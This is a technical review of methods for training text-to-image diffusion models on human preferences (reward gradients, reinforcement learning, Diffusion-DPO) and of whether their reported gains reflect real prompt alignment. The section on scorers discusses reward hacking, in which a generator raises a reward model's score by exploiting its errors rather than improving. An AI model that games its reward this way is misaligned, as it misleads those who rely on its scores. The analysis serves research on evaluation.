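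Between these updates, the generator trains on real captioned images with its original pre-training loss. The team used 625,000 LAION images selected by an aesthetic scorer, and each batch contained 64 real images and 64 prompts for ReFL. This keeps the generator close to real images, as in Lee's experiment, and slows overfitting to the reward model.

Xu's team picked a random late step because training on the last step alone was unstable and gave bad results. But Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used the same generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, and found that the last step alone gave the highest reward for a given amount of computation. In their tests, ReFL performed about the same. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, however, found that training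 through more steps helped. After equal training, the average reward was 2.91 with one step, 3.14 with ten and 3.30 with a random number up to 50. Both later teams trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), which may be why the last step caused them less trouble.

The choice of step could matter especially for prompt alignment. If the reward model can already separate good images from bad at step 30, much of the content must be settled by then. A gradient from the last ten steps can easily sharpen a face or change the lighting, but it contains little information about how to turn three dogs into four. The same network runs at every step, so late-step training may also change what happens early on, but the gradient does not measure whether that early change is an improvement.

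### The comparison on user prompts

The team compared ReFL with three other ways of training Stable Diffusion v1.4, using its own reward model in all of them. The first was Lee's reward-weighted training. The second, dataset filtering, comes from Xiaoshi Wu and colleagues and trains the generator on the highest- and lowest-scoring images, adding the words "Weird image" to the prompts of the low-scoring ones. The third, RAFT, comes from Hanze Dong and colleagues. It generates many images, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones, and repeats the process with the updated model.

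People ranked images from all the models for 466 DiffusionDB prompts and for 90 prompts that other researchers had designed to be hard. The win rates are against the original Stable Diffusion v1.4:

| Method | User prompts (%) | Hard prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| RAFT, first round | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 39.5 | 43.3 |
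| RAFT, second round | 30.9 | 33.0 |
| RAFT, third round | 21.0 | 26.2 |

ReFL did best on both sets, and reward-weighted training produced worse images than the baseline. On user prompts, RAFT roughly matched the baseline at first but got worse with each round.

Judging from the total number of wins, it is probable that the team collected one ranking per user prompt and that about a fifth of the pairs were ties. If so, the margin of error on the 58.8% is about five points either way, and ReFL's advantage over the baseline is real but modest. The 90 hard prompts seem to have several rankings each. Rankings of the same prompt are not independent, so the margin there could be as large as ten points.

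Xu's team attributes ReFL's lead to its direct use of the gradient. It says that RAFT can learn only from the best images its generator makes, which may be poor when the prompts are difficult. It also says that reward-weighted training still imitates bad images to some degree, while dataset filtering at least labels them as bad. The team notes that Lee's and Dong's teams had not trained on real users' prompts, and that the wider range of prompts led to problems that had not shown up with simpler ones.

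The results for reward-weighted training and dataset filtering fit the part of this explanation about bad images. The two methods used the same number of generated and real images, and the one that labelled its bad images did far better. The evidence for the part about the gradient is weaker. When raters compared ReFL with dataset filtering on user prompts, ReFL won only 52% of the time, which is within the margin of error of a tie. On the hard prompts, ReFL beat the baseline by more than dataset filtering did, but those results are less certain.

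The test also put reward-weighted training at a disadvantage. In Lee's experiment, rewards could approach 0 for a bad image and 1 for a good one. The rewards from Xu's model are roughly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the team rescaled them so that the lowest in the sample became 0 and the highest became 1. Among 20,000 normally distributed values, the extremes are typically about four standard deviations from the mean. An image one standard deviation better than average would then get a weight of 0.63, and one equally far below average would get 0.38. A clearly better image would count less than twice as much as a clearly worse one, whereas the weights in Lee's setup could differ by a factor of nine or more.

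So the generator was training on its own images with nearly equal weights, which unsurprisingly failed to improve them. The training was also much shorter, with one pass through the data, whereas Lee's team used each generated image about 65 times. The result shows that reward-weighted training can fail on varied prompts when the weights are this flat, but not how the method would have done with a reward model and settings chosen to suit it.

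RAFT's decline may have a similar cause. In each round, the team generated 100,000 images and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring ones, and it does not mention mixing in real images. Lee's team had found that training on generated images alone nearly doubled FID. ReFL, reward-weighted training and dataset filtering all had real images to counteract this.

In another test, the team compared ReFL with best-of-n selection. Images that the reward model picked from 64 candidates won 73.3% of comparisons with the baseline on user prompts, while images from the ReFL model won 58.4%. Selection and fine-tuning had been nearly equal in Lee's experiment, but there the scorer picked four images from only 16. Training with ReFL evidently gave the generator less than half of the improvement that Xu's reward model could offer.

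The same test suggests that ReFL raised the reward by more than it raised people's opinion of the images. The ReFL model's average reward was 0.61, up from 0.11 for the baseline. Images that a different scorer, HPS, had picked from 64 candidates averaged almost the same, 0.63, on Xu's reward model. People preferred those images to the baseline's 67.2% of the time, but preferred ReFL's images to the baseline's nine points less often.

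### Who the raters were and what they judged

Xu's team does not name the raters in the main comparison. It says the procedure was consistent with an earlier test in the study, in which the authors themselves ranked images from six generators. The conference slides for *ImageReward* add only that people sorted several images for each prompt. The authors may therefore have judged their own method against its rivals, and they describe no step to hide which model made which image. The 58.4% win rate in the best-of-64 comparison, where the team calls the raters annotators, is some reassurance, but the team does not identify those annotators either.

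The raters also ranked the images by overall preference, following the procedure used for the training data, in which fidelity usually outranked alignment. The team reports no separate votes on alignment. In one of its examples, only the ReFL model drew the "long pointy ears" in the prompt. That is an improvement in alignment, but the team chose the example. A generator that improved only by drawing better faces and fewer extra limbs could have produced the same win rates.

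Prabhudesai and colleagues did ask about alignment separately. They trained Stable Diffusion with their own reward-gradient method, AlignProp, and with HPSv2, a reward model based on the HPD v2 comparisons. They then collected 500 responses for each task from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk:

| AlignProp compared with | Preferred on fidelity (%) | Preferred on alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 79.2 | 65.6 |
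| ReFL | 71.2 | 65.0 |

Reward gradients can improve prompt alignment as people judge it, although the gain in fidelity was larger. In the same table, AlignProp beat ReFL on alignment almost as often as it beat the untrained model, which suggests that ReFL had barely improved alignment. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the table's percentages imply that ReFL would beat the original Stable Diffusion about 51% of the time on alignment and 61% on fidelity. The alignment estimate could be off by six or seven points either way, and Prabhudesai and colleagues had reason to want ReFL to look weak. Still, we would expect this pattern if most of the 58.8% in Xu's comparison came from better-looking images.

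An automatic checker, GenEval, gives a slightly better result. In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) reran ReFL on FLUX.1-dev, a much newer generator, with a later version of HPSv2 as the reward. The GenEval score rose from 63.3 to 65.9. Most of the gain came from placing objects correctly (17.8 to 22.3) and giving two objects the right colours (40.3 to 47.8), while counting improved by less than two points. The reward rose by 30%. The total GenEval gain is small given the checker's own errors, but it came from training on general preferences, with no reward for any of GenEval's tasks.

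### Later reward-gradient methods

Much of the later work has tried to give the generator a better gradient than ReFL does. Clark and colleagues scored the finished image with the reward model instead of scoring an early prediction. To get more out of each image with little extra compute, they also added a little noise to it several times and summed the resulting gradients, which made training about twice as fast as ReFL. On the LAION aesthetic score, their method learned more than 200 times faster than an online reinforcement learning method that does not use gradients. With long enough training, though, the generator collapsed into making very similar high-scoring images.

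Wang and colleagues describe ReFL and its successors as differing in a few design choices, such as which image the reward model scores and which denoising steps receive a gradient. In their own variants, the reward model scores the finished image, and the gradient goes to steps throughout the process. The best variant raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score to 69.9, four points above ReFL. This fits the idea that training only the late steps is a poor way to correct an image's content, although the variants also differ from ReFL in other ways.

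Passaro and colleagues compute the reward gradient once, on a finished image, without passing it back through the denoising steps. They then add random amounts of noise to that image and, at each noise level, train the generator to shift its prediction in the direction of the gradient, so steps with a lot of noise also get a training signal. This is an approximation because it assumes that a small change to the noisy image would carry over unchanged to the finished one.

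Even with a more accurate gradient, training still pushes the generator toward whatever the reward model scores highly. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) reports that both ReFL and Clark's method were prone to overfitting on Stable Diffusion 3, so its comparison used checkpoints from before the images had deteriorated much. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare the problem to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image greatly alter a classifier's output. They reduce it by training on the lowest reward found among slightly altered versions of each image, so the generator gains less from high scores that a slight change in the pixels would undo.

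## The case for human feedback: reinforcement learning and preference pairs

Reward-gradient training needs a reward model with a usable gradient and enough memory to store the generator's intermediate calculations for every denoising step it trains. Two very similar methods published in May 2023 need only the final score of each image. Fan and colleagues introduced DPOK, and *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO. Both use online reinforcement learning. Later that year, other researchers trained generators directly on preference pairs, without a reward model.

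### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning suits problems like chess, where a program makes many moves and gets a result only at the end. Both teams describe image generation in these terms. At each denoising step, the model takes a prompt, a step number and a noisy image, and its move is to choose a slightly cleaner image. Every move earns a reward of zero except the last, which earns the score of the finished image. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls this an unusual case, partly because training starts from a generator that is already good.

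The moves include an element of chance. The network predicts an average for the next image, and the sampling program draws the image itself from a normal distribution around that average, with a fixed spread σ. The probability of each move then has a simple formula:

log p(next image) = constant − |next image − predicted average|² / (2σ²)

As Black and colleagues point out, reward-weighted training treats generating the whole image as a single step. It therefore relies on a bound on the probability of the finished image, even though the probability of each denoising step can be computed exactly.

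Training raises the average reward with an update called the policy gradient:

update = average over generated images of [reward × sum over steps of the gradient of log p(next image given current image and prompt)]

Suppose at one step the network predicts 0.50 for some value in the image, and the random draw gives 0.53. The update moves the prediction toward 0.53 if the finished image gets a positive reward, and away from it if the reward is negative. One image provides almost no evidence about whether 0.53 was a good choice, because the same reward applies to every value at every step. Over thousands of images, though, the choices that tend to precede high rewards become more likely.

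In Lee's experiment, every weight was positive and no term made bad images less likely. Fan and colleagues instead used ImageReward, the reward model from Xu's study, which gives negative scores to below-average images, and the policy gradient makes those images less likely. When they ran reward-weighted training with the same scores, they had to replace negative weights with zero because training could otherwise fail.

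The policy gradient also trains every denoising step, including the early ones that probably determine how many objects an image contains, whereas ReFL trained only late steps. But the signal is much noisier than a reward model's gradient. Lamba and colleagues note that a fault in the finished image could come from an early or late step, and a single final reward does not show which.

One remedy is to subtract the expected reward. In some runs, Fan and colleagues trained a second network to predict the final reward from a half-finished image, then trained the generator on the difference between the actual reward and this prediction. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the average ImageReward score after training from 0.86 to 1.51. The team also used each batch of images for five updates instead of one. Because the generator changes slightly with each update, the program multiplies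 each step's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and limits how far that ratio can move.

Black and colleagues compared DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision, with reward-weighted training. For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached higher rewards, even when they repeated reward-weighted training over several rounds with fresh images. However, two of the three tasks were to make image files smaller or larger, and the third was to raise the LAION aesthetic score. Only the aesthetic scorer learned from human ratings, and none of the tasks involved prompt alignment. So the comparison shows that DDPO is better at raising a score, whatever the score measures. Later online methods include group-relative training, which compares each image's reward with those of other images for the same prompt and often uses rewards from automatic checkers.

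### The KL penalty as a sum over steps

A generator trained only to maximize reward can lose what it learned in pre-training. Fan and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Ideally, the penalty would compare the trained model's finished images with the baseline's, but this is impractical because the probability of a finished image is a sum over all the denoising routes that could lead to it.

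The team penalised the routes instead. If two models follow the same distribution of routes, they must produce the same distribution of finished images, and in general the images can't differ by more than the routes do. Each step depends only on the one before it, so the divergence between routes splits into a sum:

KL(finished images) ≤ sum over steps of the average KL(trained model's step, baseline's step)

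Both models draw their next image from a normal distribution with the same spread, so each term on the right is simple:

KL at one step = |trained model's average − baseline's average|² / (2σ²)

At every step, the program runs the baseline on the same noisy image and penalises the squared difference between the two models' predictions. This penalty is stricter than necessary because it also counts differences in the intermediate predictions of models that would produce the same final images.

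The team tested the penalty by training on the prompt "A green colored rabbit" with and without it. Without the penalty, the images could have oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, the ImageReward and LAION aesthetic scores were both high. The penalty had usually lowered the reward in reward-weighted training. The team attributes the difference to reinforcement learning applying the penalty to images the current model is making, while reward-weighted training applies it only to a fixed set made before training began.

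### What DPOK improved

Most of the DPOK experiments trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on one prompt at a time. The four main prompts were for a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. Each run generated 20,000 images of its prompt, and the ImageReward score rose for all four. In the example images, training added wolves to reach the right number and replaced an astronaut on the moon with a dog.

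The prompt "Four roses" gave the most striking result. Four Roses is also a brand of whiskey, and Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey-related images, evidently because it had learned the name from web pages about the brand. These images scored poorly on ImageReward. After training, the model drew flowers, and the average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Human feedback had taught it what people usually mean by the words. The gain came from drawing roses instead of whiskey, however, and the higher score does not show that the model drew four of them.

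The team also trained on larger sets of prompts, with 50,000 generated images per run. DrawBench is a collection of prompts meant to be hard for image generators.

| Training prompts | ImageReward, before and after | Aesthetic score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 104 from MS-COCO | 0.22 → 0.55 | 5.39 → 5.43 |
| 183 from DrawBench | 0.13 → 0.58 | 5.31 → 5.35 |

These numbers are weak evidence of better prompt alignment. ImageReward was both the training reward and the test, so the scores would also rise if the generator had learned to exploit the reward model's errors. The test also reused the training prompts, each of which had already been used for hundreds of training images. The rises are also modest. In Xu's study, ReFL raised the same score by 0.50, but people preferred its images to the baseline's only 58% of the time.

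It helps that ImageReward is a better judge of simple prompts than of the long ones people type. Fan and colleagues collected good-or-bad labels for images of simple prompts and paired images with different labels. They then checked how often each scorer ranked the two images as people had:

| Prompts | ImageReward (%) | CLIP score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| Location | 79.7 | 80.6 |
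| Several objects | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| Count | 73.7 | 66.1 |
| Real users' prompts | 65.1 | 54.8 |

Xu's annotators ranked images by overall preference, but the reward model trained on their rankings usually gives an image a lower score when a rabbit is the wrong colour. A higher score on a colour prompt therefore probably means that the image matches the prompt better. A higher score is weaker evidence when the prompt specifies a number of objects, because the model scores the wrong image higher in more than a quarter of those pairs.

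The human test does not settle the matter, because it left out the baseline. For the four single prompts, eight raters compared sets of four images from the reinforcement-learning model with sets from a reward-weighted model. They preferred the reinforcement-learning model on both alignment and image quality. But in Xu's study, reward-weighted training with this same reward model produced worse images than the baseline, so a model could beat the reward-weighted one without beating the baseline. On these four prompts, however, the reward-weighted model scored higher than the baseline on ImageReward, so the reinforcement-learning model was probably better than the baseline too.

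Fan and colleagues also argue that online training, unlike reward-weighted training, can go beyond what the baseline produces. A DDPO experiment gives some support for this, though its rewards came from a vision-language model instead of people. Black and colleagues report that the pre-trained model never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", and that training on this prompt alone would probably have failed for lack of any reward to learn from. The model improved on the prompt because they also trained it on other animals and activities, and what it learned from those carried over.

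### Preference pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method developed for language models, does not need the reward model or the tens of thousands of new images that reinforcement learning requires. Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted it to image generators in 2023 as Diffusion-DPO.

As Liu and colleagues explain, DPO starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the baseline. This objective has a known best solution. The ideal generator produces each image with probability

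ideal p(image) = baseline p(image) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log[ideal p(image) / baseline p(image)] + β × log Z

So an image's reward depends on how much more often the ideal generator would make it than the baseline does. Putting this into the standard loss for preference pairs makes Z cancel, because both images have the same prompt:

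loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log ratio for the preferred image − log ratio for the rejected image])

Each log ratio compares the generator in training with a frozen copy of the baseline, called the reference. Suppose β is 1, and the generator has become twice as likely as the reference to produce the preferred image and half as likely to produce the rejected one. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, the difference of their logarithms is 1.39, and the sigmoid of that difference is 0.8, which is the implied probability that a person prefers the first image. The generator and the reference together serve as the reward model, so a separate one doesn't have to be trained.

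The probability of a finished image is again out of reach, and the solution is again to work with denoising steps. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, give code for a loss of this kind. One update goes as follows:

1. The program takes a prompt with its preferred and rejected images, picks a random noise level, and adds the same noise to both.
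2. The model in training and the frozen reference each estimate the noise in both images.
3. For each image, the program subtracts the reference's squared error from the model's squared error.
4. The loss is −log sigmoid(−B × [difference for the preferred image − difference for the rejected image]), where B is a large constant that includes β.

The two models start out identical, so both differences are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then brings the model's error on the preferred image to 0.0005 below the reference's, and its error on the rejected image to 0.0003 above. The model is now better than the reference at recovering the preferred image from noise, and worse at recovering the rejected one. With B at 1,000, the number inside the sigmoid is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.37. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses essentially the same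 loss to adapt generators to different users' views of what is harmful.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two differences. If the model's error rose by 0.0005 on the preferred image and by 0.0013 on the rejected one, the loss would also be 0.37, even though the model would have become worse at both. A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee that preferred images become more likely, and testing is needed to show whether the model has improved.

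This method learns from existing images, usually made by other generators, and generates none during training. Training therefore provides no feedback on whether people would like the updated model's images. But there is also no fixed scorer whose errors the generator could learn to exploit, although it can still overfit to the pairs.

### Supervised fine-tuning, Diffusion-DPO and DMPO

Li and colleagues at Stanford University compared several of these methods on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of users' choices between images on a public image-generation website. After the team removed ties, the dataset contained 851,293 preference pairs for 58,960 prompts. Users picked the image they liked better, so the pairs record overall preference.

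DMPO, the method from Li's team, uses the same four errors as Diffusion-DPO in a different loss. The team argues that Diffusion-DPO spreads its probability over everything people might like, and so misses what they like most. DMPO penalises the model for producing images outside the preferred region, which makes it concentrate on the most popular kind. In a toy experiment with two preferred clusters of points in a 6:4 ratio, DMPO concentrated on the larger one. That could be a drawback where people's tastes differ, but people rarely disagree about counts, such as whether an image shows four dogs.

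The two losses also differ in that Diffusion-DPO's keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected image widens, while DMPO's reaches a minimum and then rises. With the setting used for SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL), the minimum is where the model implies a 99% chance that people would choose the preferred image. Beyond that point, training narrows the gap.

The next table gives results for SDXL on PartiPrompts, a set of more than 1,600 varied test prompts. Supervised fine-tuning here means training only on the preferred images. The win rate is the share of prompts for which the scorer rated the trained model's image above the original SDXL's.

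| Model | CLIP score | CLIP win rate (%) | ImageReward | ImageReward win rate (%) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, no feedback | 0.3551 | | 0.60 | | 5.76 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.3531 | 50.8 | 0.70 | 56.7 | 5.72 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.3688 | 60.6 | 0.95 | 69.3 | 5.79 |
| DMPO | 0.3769 | 61.5 | 1.04 | 71.8 | 5.86 |

This is better evidence than DPOK's scores because neither CLIP nor ImageReward supplied the training signal. CLIP score is also meant to measure how well an image matches its text, and a rise of 0.014 to 0.022 is large for this measure. For comparison, Betker and colleagues found a gap of 0.015 between SDXL and DALL-E 3 on another set of prompts. The aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, barely moved. If preference training had only made SDXL's images prettier, we would expect the aesthetic score to rise and the CLIP score to barely move.

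The rejected images evidently matter. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images alone did not improve the CLIP score over the baseline, although it did help the weaker Stable Diffusion v1.5. Preferred images have many features unrelated to why people chose them, and comparing them with rejected images for the same prompt filters out some of these features.

DMPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO on SDXL is small. In a direct comparison on these prompts, DMPO scored higher on CLIP 53% of the time and on ImageReward 52% of the time. The DMPO team also chose the best checkpoint from each of its own training runs but used the released version of Diffusion-DPO.

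*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), by another group, also compares the released Diffusion-DPO model with SDXL. On PartiPrompts, Diffusion-DPO had the higher CLIP score for 57% of prompts, compared with the 61% that Li's team found, and the higher aesthetic score for 58%. By these figures, looks improved about as much as alignment. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, Diffusion-DPO won on CLIP score for 61% and on aesthetic score for 51%. The gain in CLIP score appears in both studies and on both sets of prompts, but how it compares with the gain in looks is uncertain.

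Newer methods seem to shift the balance toward appearance. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) tested an online version of Diffusion-DPO and its own method, Diff.-NPO, on SDXL. On PartiPrompts, the two methods beat the original model on ImageReward for 80% and 87% of prompts, and on aesthetic score for 77% and 85%, compared with 50 to 60% for the earlier models. This makes a higher ImageReward score harder to interpret, because ImageReward was trained on rankings in which appearance counted heavily.

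### What people said about prompt alignment

CLIP and ImageReward both make many mistakes, so the most useful tests asked people how well images matched their prompts and included the untuned model for comparison. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3, describes one such test. The team applied Diffusion-DPO to base models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, training a small set of added weights for 4,000 and 2,000 updates respectively. People then compared images from the tuned and untuned models for 128 captions from PartiPrompts, with about three voters per comparison. They preferred the tuned models for both prompt following and general quality.

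This is among the most direct evidence that preference pairs improve alignment. The baselines were much stronger than Stable Diffusion v1.5, and the captions were not simple templates. The team also observed better spelling in the tuned models' images, which counts as alignment when the prompt asks for a sign with certain words. But with 128 captions, the margin of error on a win rate is about nine percentage points either way. People may also give an image credit for following the prompt because they like it better overall.

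Li and colleagues tried to separate these judgements. They showed people two images for a prompt and asked which they preferred, which was more appealing regardless of the prompt, and which "better matches the text description". Two or three people judged each of 500 pairs, drawn from 100 prompts. DMPO won on all three questions against every rival. Five pairs per prompt imply five rivals, but the team names only four, all trained models. The fifth was presumably the untrained Stable Diffusion v1.5, which is on the team's list of evaluated models.

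All the models in the user study were versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5, so the study does not directly confirm the SDXL results. This is also the generator on which DMPO improved looks the most. On PartiPrompts, DMPO beat Stable Diffusion v1.5 on aesthetic score for 72% of prompts and on CLIP score for 62%. Participants answered a separate question about how well each image matched the text, which helps, but a much prettier image may still have won some of those votes.

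The most recent human comparison with an untrained model is a warning about overall preference. For *Seeing Through Preferences* (November 2026), the team applied Diffusion-DPO to 7,459 human-labelled pairs. It also trained a second version on an expanded set. To expand it, a program took each preferred image, made 100 damaged copies with effects such as blur, noise, warping and compression, and used a selection of them as new rejected images. Three annotators then ranked images from the untrained model and the two trained ones. The table gives the share of first places, averaged over three sets of 100 prompts:

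| Generator | Untrained (%) | Human pairs only (%) | Expanded pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 19 | 18 | 63 |
| SDXL | 16 | 20 | 64 |

The human pairs alone made almost no difference, perhaps because there were so few. The damaged copies made a large difference, but those pairs contain little information about whether an image matches its prompt, since a blurred picture of three dogs still shows three dogs. The exceptions are pairs where the program erased part of the picture. The annotators ranked images on alignment, aesthetics and coherence together, so much of the win probably came from cleaner images. Scores did rise, across several kinds of prompt, on an automatic test in which a vision-language model answers questions about each image. That may reflect better alignment, or the questions may be easier to answer from a clearer picture.

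## The objection that the scorers are poor judges and can be exploited

Much of the evidence for reward training and DPO consists of scores from other programs, and several research teams doubt that a higher score means better prompt alignment. A reward model learns from a limited set of human judgements, so it overrates some bad images. Training raises the score by whatever change is easiest, which may be drawing the missing fourth dog or adding a colour or texture that the reward model overrates. Longer or more powerful training exploits more of these weaknesses. If researchers then test the generator with the same reward model, or with another that makes similar mistakes, the score rises whether or not the images match their prompts better.

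Researchers call this reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward as hackable if a generator could get the highest possible reward and still be worse than the pre-trained baseline by the standard people care about. Others use "reward hacking" more loosely, for any rise in reward that does not bring the intended improvement.

If a reward model's mistakes were random, they would mostly cancel out over thousands of images, and even a scorer that was right 65% of the time would push the generator in the right direction. The objection therefore depends on the mistakes being systematic, so that the same kind of bad image keeps getting a high score.

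### How well reward models judge alignment

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, tested whether reward models can tell images that match their prompts from images that do not. Their benchmark, TIA2, has 550 prompts, each with 50 images from Stable Diffusion v2.1. A hundred prompts come from existing collections and cover styles, colours, positions and written text. Another 150 ask for one to six of some object, and 300 ask for two different objects, such as a deer and a truck. Three people marked each image good or bad, and the majority vote set its label. The team told them to judge alignment with the prompt first, and to consider fidelity only if it was poor enough to affect alignment.

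The table gives each scorer's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random good image above a random bad one for the same prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. BLIP-2 is the successor to BLIP, and TextNorm is the team's own method.

| Scorer | Mixed prompts | Counts | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
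| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

ImageReward and PickScore, which were trained on human choices, did better than CLIP and BLIP-2 on every kind of prompt. Human feedback evidently taught them something about alignment, even though the people who gave it were judging overall preference. But ImageReward scored the wrong image higher in about a quarter of the pairs for mixed and two-object prompts, and in a third for prompts about counts.

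The results for individual prompts show that the errors on counts are systematic. Averaged over the 25 objects, AUROC depended heavily on the number in the prompt:

| Number of objects | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Four | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Six | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

At four objects, ImageReward performed close to chance. Training with this reward did add wolves to DPOK's example images for four wolves, so it was of some use there. In general, though, a scorer that cannot distinguish the right number of objects from the wrong one does little to teach the generator to draw the right number, while still rewarding anything else that raises the score.

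Such errors can do harm even without training. Kim and colleagues used each scorer to pick the best of 16, 64 and 256 images. With BLIP-2, the chosen images got worse as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool contains more images the scorer overrates. The other scorers did better, but some of the images they picked showed objects only partly in view.

### Comparing the prompt with contrasting prompts

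TextNorm tries to correct a reward model without retraining it. For each prompt, a program writes several contrasting prompts that are similar in form but different in meaning. If the prompt is "a photo of two dogs", the contrasting prompts might include "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". For more complex prompts, a language model writes the alternatives, guided by examples of mistakes that image generators often make. The reward model scores the image against all of them. TextNorm then calculates a new score with nearly the same formula that Lee's team used for prompt classification:

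TextNorm score = exp(reward for the prompt / T) / sum over the prompt and its contrasting prompts of exp(reward / T)

Suppose an image of three dogs gets a reward of 1.4 for the prompt "two dogs" and 1.6 for "three dogs", while an image of two dogs gets 1.2 and 0.4. For "two dogs", the raw reward ranks the wrong image higher. With T at 1 and one contrasting prompt, the wrong image's score becomes 0.45 and the right one's 0.69, so the right image now ranks higher. An attractive picture tends to get a high reward with every prompt, and the division removes much of that advantage.

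The version in the tables also combines ImageReward with PickScore. For count and mixed prompts, it averages their TextNorm scores and subtracts a penalty when they disagree. This combination accounts for most of the improvement. Over the whole benchmark, PickScore alone had an AUROC of 0.764. Contrasting prompts raised it to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822. Random contrasting prompts lowered it to 0.641, so the method depends on choosing alternatives that describe likely mistakes. The team also tuned TextNorm's settings on TIA2, which gave it an advantage over the other scorers.

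For a human evaluation, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 on different rewards and had three annotators compare sets of four images for 30 of the TIA2 prompts. With reward-weighted training, the TextNorm model won about twice as many alignment comparisons as it lost, both against the original model and against models trained with ImageReward or PickScore. Its image quality was about the same or slightly better. With DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, the alignment gain was larger but image quality fell. The team suspects this is because it had tuned TextNorm on labels mostly about alignment, and reinforcement learning optimises a reward more strongly.

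This result partly supports the objection, since a better scorer produced a better-aligned generator from the same starting point. It is also evidence against the strong version, because the TextNorm reward consists entirely of two models trained on human choices, and people found that the generator trained with it followed prompts better than the baseline. However, the test was small, and its prompts came from the benchmark the team had used for tuning.

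### Testing with a scorer like the training reward

Testing with a different reward model is less circular than reporting the training reward, as DPOK did, and it does catch some failures. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with four reward-gradient methods, always using HPSv2 as the reward. These are the results for three of them on DrawBench prompts:

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
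|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| Clark's method (a low-variance version) | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |

HPS rose under all three methods, but PickScore fell slightly under two of them. With ReFL, all three scores rose, which is harder to explain as an exploit of HPSv2 alone. Yet all three scorers learned from people's overall preferences, so they may overrate some of the same things. For example, all three scores could rise if training made the colours richer but left the content unchanged.

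Automatic checkers can create the same problem. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured its size by comparing Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that other researchers had trained with Flow-GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method. The training reward came from GenEval's object detector rather than human feedback, but the test shows what happens when a judge resembles the reward. For each of 398 new prompts, a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from the original model, and people judged this image and one image from the trained model. They found 70.4% of the picked images and 75.9% of the trained model's images correct, a difference of 5.5 points. With a judge that worked like the training reward, using a different detector but the same colour classifier, the difference was 10.8 points.

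The judge passed 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the untrained model's. With error rates like these, it would give the trained model a lead of about six points even if both models were right 70% of the time. Most of the imbalance was on prompts with colours, but using an unrelated colour classifier instead did not remove the imbalance. The gap between this judge and people was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the many tests in the study, so its exact size is uncertain.

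A vision-language model used as the judge erred in the opposite direction, putting the picked images half a point ahead of the trained model's. It passed 35% of the wrong picks but only 19% of the trained model's wrong images. Another vision-language model had made the picks, so it had favoured images whose faults such models miss. Bhatnagar concludes that the judge should differ in kind from both the reward and the picker, or that people should check the chosen images. In this case people also put the trained model ahead, but by about half as much as the detector-based judge did.

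### GenEval and human judgement

GenEval is the most common alignment test in this research. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, checked whether it still agrees with people as well as it did at its release. They collected 23,226 human judgements of images from eight generators, with three people judging each image. The annotators answered a separate question about image quality, to keep it from influencing their answers on alignment. The table gives the share of correct images for six of the generators:

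| Generator | According to GenEval (%) | According to people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
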